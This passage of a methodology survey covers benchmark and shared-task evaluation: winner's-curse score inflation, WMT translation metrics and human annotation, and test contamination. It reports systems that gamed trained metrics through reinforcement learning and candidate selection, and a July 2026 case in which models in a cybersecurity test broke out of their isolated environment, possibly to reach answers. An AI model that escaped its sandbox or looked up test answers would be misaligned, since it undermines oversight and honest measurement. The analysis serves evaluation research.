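The formula for the best of one team's runs also covers the best of many teams' single runs. For twenty equally good systems with a true accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.75, it puts the winner's score about 1.4 points too high on 1,000 items. But real entries differ in quality by unknown amounts, so Xu and colleagues estimate the excess from the results themselves:

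1. From the N items in the test, draw a smaller number m, returning each item before the next draw. They use m = N^0.9, which is 268 for a test of 500.
2. Score all the systems on this draw, rank them again and find the new leader.
3. Subtract the new leader's score on the full test from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat thousands of times, average the results and multiply by √(m/N), because a smaller draw is noisier than the full test.
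5. Subtract the result from the published top score.

The draws have to be smaller because the gaps in the published ranking are partly luck. In full-size draws, a system with an accidental half-point lead wins too often, so the estimated excess is too low. Smaller draws add enough noise to outweigh such gaps. Xu and colleagues checked this on simulated tests modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each system's true score. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before correction, 0.46 after a correction with full-size draws and 0.21 with smaller ones. The typical error in a single test fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, so an individual winner's score may still be well off after correction.

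They then applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The adjustments ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were larger than one point.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Adjusted | Leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 systems |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 systems |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 systems |
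| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 systems |
| WildBench, users' requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 systems |

The adjustment depends on the winner's lead as well as the number of tasks. Tau2's telecom section has only 114 tasks, but its winner was so far ahead that the adjustment was less than 0.2 points.

Xu and colleagues find the tiers by recording each system's rank in every draw and keeping the middle 80% of its ranks. Starting from the top, they add systems to a tier as long as the rank ranges of all the systems in it share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third system, with 78.8%, came first in 26.4%.

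The size of the leading tier is much less certain than the adjusted score. If the ranges contain 95% of the ranks instead of 80%, the tier grows from 13 systems to 24. If all the tasks from one software project rise or fall together, it shrinks to four, although that calculation rests on only 12 projects. The adjustment for first place stayed between 1.1 and 1.2 points under three different assumptions about how the tasks are related. (The 0.9 points in the table are what each of the two tied leaders loses.)

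Xu and colleagues also note that the SWE-bench Verified record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of these gains were smaller than 0.9 points. They advise developers to claim a record only if their lead exceeds the estimated inflation. This is a rough guide, because luck had inflated the previous record too. A paired test between the old and new leaders would be better evidence.

### How many items are enough?

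In Xu and colleagues' model, the winner's excess shrinks with the square root of the number of items. If δ is a constant that depends on the systems, and ε is the inflation that the organisers will tolerate, then:

inflation ≈ δ/√N, so N ≥ (δ/ε)²

Halving the tolerated inflation therefore takes four times as many items. For SWE-bench Verified, δ is about 25.1 points, so limiting inflation to one point takes 631 tasks, half a point takes 2,522, and a tenth of a point takes about 63,000.

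The rule assumes that the items are independent draws from one pool, that the same systems compete on the larger test, and that the leading systems are exactly equally good while the rest are clearly worse. Exact ties are rare, so the figures are only a planning aid. When one system is truly far ahead, the correction subtracts too much. In the simulation with a ten-point gap, the real inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18. The correction can also subtract too little, because it treats the recorded answers and judgements as fixed, which leaves out the randomness that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, and because it doesn't account for contamination or for teams that tuned their systems to the test.

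### One score from several subtasks

Even with perfectly measured scores, the winner can depend on how organisers combine them. In this invented example, three systems take part in a task with three languages:

| System | Czech | German | Maasai | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 51 | **67** | 1.67 |
| B | 81 | 71 | 40 | 64 | **1.33** |
| C | 75 | 66 | 30 | 57 | 3.00 |

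A wins on average score because its 11-point lead in Maasai outweighs its one-point losses in the other two languages. B wins on average rank because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. More data would not settle this, since the two formulas measure different things. Average score suits people who care about total quality across the three languages, provided that a point means the same in each.

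A top rank often doesn't show that a system is the best. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a program that scores translations by the errors it finds, and it finds more in some languages than in others. The paper therefore ranks systems within each language pair and averages the ranks. Human translations that started from a machine draft had the best average rank, 1.3, and those done from scratch averaged 13.3. However, the first average covers six language pairs and the second covers seven. A system can get a better average rank if it enters only language pairs where the competition is weak.

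A system's rank also depends on the other entries. If C had scored 45 in Maasai instead of 30, B would have dropped to third place there, and A and B would have tied on average rank, although neither system's scores had changed. WMT's combination of automatic metrics keeps more information about the size of each lead. Kocmi and colleagues divide each metric's scores by the gap between the best system and the one a quarter of the way up from the bottom, then average the results. One very weak entry can't shrink the differences between the others, but the scale still depends on which systems are entered.

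Averaging scores also requires choosing weights. WMT's official human score counts every judged passage equally, whatever kind of text it comes from. The top-ranked English-to-Italian system scores 79.4 this way. If news, social media, speech and literature each counted for a quarter, it would score 82.1. That 2.7-point difference is almost four times the gap between first and fourth place. The other systems' scores would change too, so the ranking might stay the same, but readers can check this only if they have the results for each type of text.

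### What to publish beside the ranking

The most useful addition is a file with every system's result on every item, which Wang also recommends. With it, anyone can run a paired test, resample the items or try other weights. The file should mark which items come from the same document or source. Organisers who want to keep the gold labels secret can remove the item names and shuffle the items into the same new order for every system, which preserves the pairing and makes the labels harder to work out.

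Most readers won't analyse such a file, so the table should show a range of ranks for each system. *MathArena* (2025), a paper on mathematics competitions for language models, gives a simple way to calculate this range. If three of 20 systems are significantly better than a given system and ten are significantly worse, its rank is from 4 to 10. Where the ranges at the top overlap, the organisers should announce joint winners. They should also name the test, the threshold and any correction for multiple comparisons. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) reports all this in a short appendix, with an average and a 95% interval for each of five models and a corrected paired test for each pair of models with adjacent ranks.

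Organisers should report the winner's adjusted score next to the published one, since people will quote the winner's score as a forecast of how well the system works. They should also report how much annotators agreed and, if they have the computing resources, how much the leading systems' scores varied across several runs. If there can be only one prize, they could score the leading tier again on held-back items, because the luck that put a system in that tier would not carry over to new items.

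## Do the scores measure quality?

More test items and repeated runs make a score more precise, but it can still measure the wrong thing. In WMT's 2025 translation task, the small system that won the constrained track, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Kocmi and colleagues report that it did considerably worse than the top-rated systems when annotators later judged translations for 16 language pairs.

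The table gives human scores, out of 100, for six language pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic evaluation. The ranks in the table include a human translation for every pair except the Italian one.

| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine translation | Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
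| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system for its size. But anyone who trusted the automatic ranking would have chosen it for Japanese, where seven other translations had higher human scores, and for Egyptian Arabic, where annotators rated its output as nearly worthless.

### How a system can outscore its quality

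The automatic ranking averaged five scores for most language pairs. Three came from trained metrics (CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX), which are models that learned to predict translation quality from past human judgements. The other two came from general language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which graded each translation using a prompt called GEMBA.

Translation teams can use the same kinds of metrics inside their systems. A common method is to generate several candidate translations, score them with a metric and submit the highest-scoring one. Eleven teams reported a variant called minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the others according to a metric. Selecting this way creates a winner's curse, in which the chosen candidate's score tends to overstate its quality because part of its lead is luck with the metric.

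Suppose that the candidates for a passage differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the metric's errors have the same standard deviation. The metric's scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The expected maximum of eight draws is 1.42, so the best of eight candidates scores about 6 points above the average candidate. Half of this gain is real. If the organisers use a related metric, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the team's metric, they see:

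gain on the related metric = 3.0 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 5.4 points

A human judge whose errors were independent of the metric's would see a gain of only 3.0 points. The method improves the translations, but the automatic ranking is based on a gain almost twice as large.

Training a model to score well on a metric can inflate its scores further, because the model learns to write in whatever way the metric overrates. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards. The rewards came from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric in the automatic ranking, and from GEMBA run on a third language model, DeepSeek V3. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the gap between the system's automatic and human results. They see similar drops for other systems, some of which also used metrics in training or to choose between candidate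 translations.

The separate metric scores in the preliminary ranking by Kocmi and colleagues support this explanation. The comparison is with the machine translations that people rated highest, which were Gemini 2.5 Pro's for Czech and GPT-4.1's for Egyptian Arabic.

| Scorer | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini | Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Arabic: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | **0.658** | 0.633 | **0.658** | 0.534 |
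| XCOMET | **0.639** | 0.574 | **0.388** | 0.265 |
| MetricX (nearer zero is better) | **−5.5** | −6.2 | **−5.7** | −7.8 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | **83.8** | 76.3 | **78.4** |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | **91.5** | 75.0 | **84.1** |
| People | 87.1 | **88.7** | 3.2 | **77.0** |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher. Both language models agreed with the human raters, though Command A did so only by a very small margin in Czech. In Arabic, GPT-4.1 was grading its own translation, but Command A agreed with it. The three trained metrics made the same mistake, so averaging several metrics, which was meant to cancel out their individual faults, couldn't correct it.

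Metric training alone can hardly explain a score of 3.2 in Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues found that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect. Trained metrics usually don't receive the name of the target language, so they can give full marks to a fluent translation in the wrong dialect. The GEMBA prompt names the language, which may be why the two language models scored GPT-4.1 higher. But they still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT about 75 points, so their scores reflected little of what the annotators objected to.

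The automatic ranking was also a poor way to choose systems for human evaluation in this language pair. GPT-4.1 ranked tenth and Command A fifteenth, but people rated them the best and second-best machine translations. Both reached the human evaluation because the organisers were able to judge 19 entries; a shortlist of the ten best automatic scores would have left out Command A.

The metrics often disagreed about individual paragraphs too. For 24% of paragraphs, the most and least favourable metrics placed the same translation at least six tenths of the ranking apart. Kocmi and colleagues tested one suspected cause, that a metric might give a high score to text copied from the English source instead of translated. They gave CometKiwi texts that were partly copied and partly translated. Its score fell from 0.55 for a full human translation to 0.23 for a full copy, and copying part of the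 text lowered the score about as much as leaving that part out. Copying therefore does not seem to inflate CometKiwi's scores, at least on average.

### How people judged the translations

For 14 of the 16 language pairs, the annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA). They read a translated paragraph in its context, marked each error as minor or major, and then scored the paragraph from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score depend less on a general impression. Each paragraph received two annotations, which let the organisers measure disagreement.

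For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators also classify each error, for example as a mistranslation or a grammar mistake. A formula then sets the overall score instead of the annotator. It subtracts points for each error, generally one if it is minor and five if it is major, so a paragraph with two minor errors and one major error gets −7. MQM scores therefore depend less on the annotator's overall impression, but the fixed penalties may not match how much harm an error does in a particular text.

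The organisers also made the test harder. For news, speech and social media, they used a model that predicts from the source text alone how difficult it will be to translate, kept the documents with the highest predicted difficulty, and removed garbled ones by hand. They then gave annotators the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. Annotators therefore spend their time on passages that can distinguish good systems from very good ones. But the scores describe performance on hard passages that systems translated differently, so a score of 80 doesn't mean a system would get 80 on an ordinary news article.

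Difficulty sampling also complicates comparisons between kinds of text. Fiction is not necessarily easier to translate than speech, even though literary passages scored highest and speech lowest. The organisers had too few stories to select hard ones, and the automatic transcripts supplied with the speech contained errors.

The overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat the human translation in ten of the language pairs it won. Human translations reached the top cluster in only six of the 15 pairs that included them.

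### What WMT changed in 2026

In March 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would judge all systems, and WMT dropped the preliminary automatic ranking. A team could still train on a metric, but this would help its official result only to the extent that people liked the translations. To judge every system without a much larger budget, WMT changed how annotators see the translations and how it distributes their time.

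In the old procedure, annotators saw one translation at a time. In the new one, contrastive ESA, they see several translations of the same document side by side, mark errors and score each translation. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the new procedure on the outputs of nine machine translation systems and one human translator from the 2025 English-to-Japanese task. Professional translators judged 97 passages, with one to four translations on the screen.

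| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Difference between two annotators | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points | 1.6 |

Showing annotators three translations at once cut annotation time by 31%, mainly because they had to read the source and its context only once for all three. Annotators also agreed more closely with each other. They marked fewer errors per passage with three translations on the screen than with one, although Zouhar and colleagues had expected a mistake in one translation to help annotators spot the same mistake in the next. Annotators may have stopped marking doubtful cases once they saw that every system had made the same choice, or they may have read less carefully, but the error counts aren't enough to determine which.

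Judging translations side by side could also make a translation's score depend on the others shown with it. Position on the screen and the similarity of the other translations both made very little difference. Zouhar and colleagues did find a very small but consistent effect of having a stronger translation on the same screen. Shuffling the systems spreads this effect across all of them, as long as each appears with a similar mix of others.

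WMT's other change was dynamic sampling. As WMT (2026) describes it, annotators see weaker systems less and less as the evaluation goes on. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, analyse several ways of doing this. The simplest works as follows:

1. Judge every system on the same few passages.
2. Rank the systems by their average score so far.
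3. Pick the next system to judge at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank.
4. Judge it on the next passage that it hasn't yet been judged on, and return to step 2.

With 20 systems, the current leader gets about 28% of the new judgements and the system in last place gets 1.4%, compared with 5% each under equal treatment. The rule follows from what the organisers want to know. If system m has n_m judgements, each with variance σ², its average has a variance of σ²/n_m. The organisers give each system a weight ω_m for how much its position matters to them, and want to minimise

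Σ ω_m σ²/n_m

for a fixed total number of judgements. At the best allocation, one more judgement is equally useful wherever it goes, which means that ω_m/n_m² is the same for every system. The number of judgements should therefore be proportional to √ω_m. If the organisers weight each system by 1/rank², the judgements should be proportional to 1/rank. If they care equally about every place in the ranking, equal treatment is best.

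The proof assumes that scores vary equally for all systems, but Zouhar and colleagues found that they don't in practice. The rule can also waste judgements on a leader that is already far ahead, so they offer another rule, which picks the system whose next judgement would most increase certainty about the ranking. In simulations on WMT data, dynamic allocation ranked the top systems better than an equal split of the same budget did.

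Dynamic sampling makes systems harder to compare, because they are no longer scored on the same passages. Suppose that system A gets 90 on an easy passage and 60 on a hard one, while B gets 62 on the hard one and is not scored on the easy one. A's average is 75 and B's is 62, although B did better on the only passage they share. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a score is the sum of a system's quality, a passage's difficulty and random noise. A scored 30 points higher on the easy passage, so the method estimates B's missing score as 92, which raises B's average to 77. The assumption would fail for a system that is particularly weak on easy, chatty texts, and the correction would then be wrong.

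Distinguishing the top systems more precisely can leave teams near the bottom with less information about their own. A student group in eighteenth place may get too few judgements to learn whether this year's method was better than last year's. This trade-off is reasonable for finding the best translation system, but it is a serious drawback for learning which methods fail.

Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, which gives the programme of the October 2026 conference in Budapest, lists the organisers' overview under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Teams still choose between candidate translations, but some now also compare them directly. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidates in pairs and takes a vote. The University of Amsterdam team found that this agreed much better with human judgements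 than the more usual methods of choosing by metric.

### Shared tasks that rank the metrics

Another kind of shared task compares evaluation methods. Each team receives translations by many systems and submits either a score for each passage or a list of its errors. The organisers rank the teams by how well these scores or error lists agree with human judgements.

There are several ways to measure agreement. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. Suppose that people and a metric score four translation systems like this:

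| System | People | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 86 |
| B | 88 | 90 |
| C | 70 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 54 |

People order the systems A, B, C, D, and the metric orders them B, A, C, D. Four systems form six pairs, and the metric gets all of them right except A and B:

pairwise accuracy = 5/6 ≈ 83%

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship. If x and y are the two scores of a system, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, Pearson's correlation is:

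r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation with human scores here is 0.99, because the wide gaps between the good and bad systems dominate the calculation. A metric can therefore correlate almost perfectly with human scores and still rank the wrong system first. This matters more as the leading systems get closer, because readers care most about the order of the top two, which is also the easiest to get wrong.

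The mistake about A and B is more serious if people are sure that A is better. Soft pairwise accuracy takes this into account. For each pair, it runs the same statistical test on the human scores and on the metric's scores, then subtracts the difference between the two confidence levels from 1. If the human scores give 70% confidence that A beats B and the metric's give 20%, the metric gets 0.5 for this pair. If the human scores give 99% and the metric's 1%, it gets 0.02. If the metric gets 1 on each of the other five pairs, its average is 0.92 in the first case and 0.84 in the second.

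*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to rank 48 scoring methods, including baselines and language models that the organisers prompted as judges. The methods scored outputs from the 2025 translation task, which had around 20 systems in each of 16 language pairs, and that task's human annotations served as the gold labels. Reusing the annotations saved money, but any flaw in them affects the rankings of both the translation systems and the scoring methods.

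Teams could enter three subtasks. If a system translated the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!", a method in the scoring subtask might give the translation 25%. In the error detection subtask, a team would mark the wrong words and say how serious each error is. In the correction subtask, the team would fix the translation with as few changes as possible.

Large language models did best at deciding which of two translation systems was better overall. But when the methods had to rank different translations of the same passage, three older baselines, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, took the top three rank clusters. They finished ahead of both the language models and the trained metrics that had done well in recent years. All three measure how closely a translation resembles a human reference, and chrF counts only shared sequences of characters.

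Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs further analysis. One possible reason is that a human reference in Egyptian Arabic shares fewer words with a translation in the standard language, so even a crude comparison gives the wrong dialect a lower score. Another is that some of the translation systems had optimised their output for trained metrics, which would make those metrics worse at detecting the systems' mistakes. Neither explanation would mean that counting characters is a good measure of quality in general.

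Someone choosing a translation service can average a language model's scores over hundreds of passages, which removes much of the random error. But a company that wants to send only its bad translations to a human editor needs reliable scores for single passages, and the strong system-level results are no evidence that a model can provide them.

Automatic methods still marked errors much less accurately than people did, and their accuracy varied widely between languages. Automatic correction often raised the quality score, but it also tended to move the text away from the human reference. The evaluation was partly circular because the organisers measured improvement mainly with COMET, a trained metric. A team could have gained by choosing the correction with the highest COMET score.

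The evaluation task also let other researchers contribute challenge sets, small collections of examples designed to expose particular weaknesses. These showed that automatic scoring methods could give high scores to fluent text that had little to do with the source, favoured one gender in translation, and agreed poorly with people on languages with little training data. The ordinary test would probably have missed these faults because normal text rarely contains examples that reveal them.

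### The language model as judge

The 2025 translation task also showed that a language model's own abilities limit how well it can judge translations. Kocmi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Command A grade the human translations. The Icelandic translation averaged 73, among the lowest grades across the 13 languages and language pairs. But Icelandic annotators ranked it alone in first place, ten points ahead of Gemini.

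Most of the harshness came from Command A, which scored the Icelandic translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. It also scored Estonian and Serbian much lower, and its developers had not optimised it for any of these three languages. But it scored Japanese, which it does support, almost nine points lower, so a list of supported languages is only a rough guide to a judge's reliability. A shared task that relies on one model judge can't detect this kind of error. With two judges, organisers can at least use large disagreements to decide where to ask for human judgements.

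In WMT's 2025 evaluation task, the methods received only text, including uncorrected transcripts of speech, while the human annotators could watch the videos and look at screenshots. A method might therefore have lost points for missing an error that nobody could find in the text. For the 2026 task, WMT corrected the source transcripts and gave teams the videos and screenshots. Teams could use any training data or model, within the upload limits described earlier.

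It also changed how it scores error detection. The 2025 measure counted characters, so one long error could outweigh several short ones. If a translation contains one error of 80 characters and four of five characters each, all major, a system that finds only the long one has a recall of 80% by characters but 20% by errors. The new measure matches each predicted error with a real one, calculates how much they overlap, and averages over errors. Minor errors count a quarter as much as major ones.

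WMT converts each team's error marks into quality scores for a related task, subtracting 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one. A translation with one major error normally gets 90. On the scale that Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues propose for annotators, 85 to 100 means that the translation conveys the meaning completely, but WMT defines a major error as one that confuses or misrepresents the meaning. WMT (2026) ranks the scores by their correlation with human scores. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change that correlation, so the mismatch matters only where it changes the order or spacing of the translations' scores.

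The overview of the 2026 evaluation task is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This helps organisers who cannot afford a commercial judge, and an open model also keeps the evaluation repeatable.

### How good are the human labels?

Methods that compete to agree with people can only be as good as the judgements they imitate. Some of the disagreement between annotators is random, and statisticians can estimate how much it limits the results. For English to Chinese, the correlation between two annotators in the 2025 task was 0.23. If their errors are independent, averaging two annotators raises the reliability of the score:

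reliability = 2 × 0.23/(1 + 0.23) ≈ 0.37

Even a metric that measured the true quality of every passage perfectly would have a correlation of only about √0.37, or 0.61, with these averages. To correlate more strongly, a metric would also have to reproduce the annotators' habits. The problem is much smaller for whole systems, because each system's score averages almost 400 judgements. A low correlation may also reflect small differences in quality more than careless annotation, since annotators agree easily when some translations are excellent and others are useless.

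Unreliable annotation is hard to recognise. Annotators spent an average of 23 seconds per passage on Ukrainian and 101 on Italian, but Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement. To estimate how strict and reliable each annotator was, they gave everyone working on a language the same set of passages, rather than using trick questions to catch inattentive annotators. Lavie and colleagues used the double annotations similarly, treating one annotator as a competing metric so that readers could compare a human result with the automatic ones.

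Averaging scores evens out annotators' random slips but not a misunderstanding they share, such as one in the English-to-Serbian results. The task asked for Cyrillic, but some systems wrote in Latin letters, which Serbian also uses. Annotators often marked every word of this output as an error, then gave it scores anywhere from 10 to 90. Annotators also overlooked some words that don't exist and marked some correct passages as errors.

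A researcher with translation experience therefore re-annotated 40 documents. For the system UvA-MT, the share of words marked as errors fell from 77% to 15%. Its score also fell, from 82 to 65, so the first annotators had been too harsh in marking errors and possibly too generous in scoring. Claude 4 dropped from 86 to 63, and GPT-4.1, which had led on these documents, fell behind Gemini, the human translation and Shy-hunyuan-MT. One person's opinion can't settle which scores are right, but these changes show how much a careful second reading can affect the middle of a ranking.

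To prevent such confusion, the 2026 procedure uses an interactive tutorial, a scale in steps of five points and a description of what each range means. In a small trial by Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, these changes alone, with only one translation on the screen, reduced the typical difference between two annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points. They also increased the time per passage from 151 to 167 seconds.

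In the same researchers' Japanese experiment, however, some rankings differed from those in the official 2025 evaluation. The human translation officially came first, in a cluster of its own, but it came fifth when new annotators scored the ten translations one at a time and third when three were on the screen. Mistral Medium was fourth among these ten in the official results but eighth and seventh in the experiment. Gemini and Algharb produced the two best machine translations every time. The experiment used fewer passages and left out literature, so the new procedure isn't the only possible cause of the differences. Still, whether machines appear to have overtaken human translators into Japanese depends on which of these evaluations one uses.

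### Quality beyond the error count

Error marking has a narrower meaning than quality. A translation can be free of errors and still be dull. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may be another reason for the high literary scores, since annotators who are asked to mark errors may give a high score to a translation that has none, even if it loses some of the author's voice. The researcher who re-annotated the Serbian documents tried to fill this gap by marking "rewards", passages that departed from the wording of the source but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. The final score then combined both:

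total = 100 − % of words in errors + % of words in rewards

GemTrans, which had been in the middle of the official ranking, had the most rewards, at 5.7% of its words compared with 4.2% for the human translation and 1.0% for GPT-4.1. It made more errors than GPT-4.1 but had a higher total, 96.1 against 92.6. A novelist might consider GemTrans the better translator, while a company translating safety instructions would want the system with fewer errors.

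WMT has long used test suites as a partial remedy. These are extra test sets that outside researchers build and evaluate. In 2025, six test suites added more than 72,000 passages to test areas such as legal terms, sports vocabulary and deliberately tricky grammar. The Yandex system tied for first place on a set of difficult English-to-Russian constructions, but placed about eighth in the main ranking.

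A test suite can also reveal a fault that a good average score hides. One suite contained 1,000 product reviews written in the first person, which often can't be translated into Russian or Serbian without choosing a gender for the writer. Most systems used masculine forms more often. Some looked balanced overall, but only because they used masculine forms for some kinds of product and feminine forms for others.

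Test suites have their own validity problems. One suite on informal English, with spellings such as "mooooorreeee", used CometKiwi scores and ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for Icelandic, Russian and Serbian. Its developers found that some systems scored higher on the metric for copying such words unchanged.

For 2026, WMT added instructions to the passages in its main test. A system might have to use a formal tone, follow a glossary, keep a file's formatting or reproduce a writer's slang, and annotators were to count any failure as an error. This makes the human score a better measure of what clients ask of translators. But a system can now rank below a less fluent one because it ignored an instruction, so readers need separate results for fluency, accuracy and instruction-following to know why it lost.

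## Can test data stay unseen and be reused as a benchmark?

A test item can enter a model's training data at several stages, and each needs its own protection. The source text may be online before the organisers choose it, teams and AI companies receive the input during the test phase, and organisers often publish the gold labels afterwards.

| Stage | What can leak | Protection | What can still go wrong |
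|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | The source text, or documents that contain the answer | Recent or newly written sources | The facts behind a new item may be old |
| Test phase | The inputs | Withheld labels, or software run offline | Someone labels the inputs, or a system looks up the answers |
| After the event | Inputs and gold labels together | Delayed release | Outsiders can't check the results in the meantime |
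| Later reuse | Copies, discussions and published outputs | New items each year | Raw scores from different years aren't comparable |

### Before the event

For WMT's 2025 translation task, Kocmi and colleagues looked for texts too recent for most models to have been trained on. They took social media threads from March and April 2025 and an English story that its writer published online that April. But the two Japanese stories dated from 1938 and 1942 and came from a public digital archive, so many models had probably been trained on them. The Chinese reference translations were new, so those models would have seen only the source text, and it is unclear how much that helps them.

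Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, answered this with an experiment on the 2023 WMT test. They first removed any test examples that they found in the training data (681 examples, about 7%, in which a single match covered more than 70% of the source or the reference). They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, putting test examples back in 42 different ways for each model size. They varied the number of copies, the point in training and whether the examples included the source, the reference or both. As a control, they used the 2024 test, which they had kept out of the training data. When the models were given only source texts, scores rose hardly any more on the 2023 test than on the 2024 test.

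Knowing a story doesn't give a model its translation, but in other tasks the source may contain the answer. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test written from published case reports. Although nobody has leaked the questions, a model can recall the diagnosis from the report.

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways information can inflate a score. A model's training data may contain the test item itself, the documents behind it, a later report of how an event turned out, or so many similar items that the model can follow a familiar pattern. The model may also find the answer during the test. Keeping the test set private prevents only the first of these. Organisers of a forecasting task, for example, also have to ask about events that haven't happened yet.

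### During the test phase

In WMT's 2026 task, teams had the inputs for two weeks before the deadline. WMT also planned to collect translations from online services and popular language models in that period, so some AI companies would receive the inputs even if no team used a commercial model. Withholding the labels is a good protection, given how little Kocyigit and colleagues' models gained from source texts alone, but it is weaker if a company or team has people or a stronger model label the inputs. Organizers can keep the inputs from both teams and companies by running submitted software offline, where the models allow it.

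Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took another precaution when they sent a private set of maths problems to several companies. They thought the companies probably wouldn't train on the problems, but they held back a few anyway. If a later model does much better on the problems the companies received than on the reserve, that would be evidence of a leak. A reserve can't prevent a leak, though, and a very small one would detect only a large effect.

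A system that can use tools may also look up answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues describe answers left in the test environment's files, answers on the open web, and answers a system reaches by breaking out of its isolated environment. In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test broke out, although accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. The makers of a dataset therefore can't guarantee in advance that a system won't look up the answers. Whoever runs the test has to record what the system could access and check what it did.

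Few documents give enough detail for readers to judge this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 model reports and evaluation papers, none of which addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed about when a question applied, so the rates for individual routes are uncertain.

### After the labels are public

Publishing the gold labels creates a much larger risk. When Kocyigit and colleagues trained models on source texts together with their reference translations, BLEU rose by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. The average system in WMT's 2006 task scored less than 30 in total. The gain was up to 26 points larger on the 2023 test than on the 2024 test, so better translation ability can't fully explain it. The final score was inflated most when the examples were spread throughout training, which is also how stray copies would normally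 enter a large web collection.

Test data can also contaminate a model during fine-tuning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model trained on 10,000 clean samples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean samples. The score on one mathematics competition rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, but on another it stayed at 77.5%.

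In these experiments, the researchers chose what to leak, but for existing models they usually have to infer contamination from test results. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested for it by imitating GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with a similar number of steps and similar-sized answers. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem from a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

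Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) quotes drops of up to 13% from this study, but the version of the study with results up to July 2024 gives 8%. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

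Finding a test item in a model's training data doesn't show how much it raised the score, because a strong model may not need to remember the item to answer it correctly. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect directly with 2,048 programming tasks. In each task, a model chose one of four values, and the correct one was arbitrary, so nobody could work it out from the question. For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained two add-ons, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Every task therefore had scores with and without exposure to its answer.

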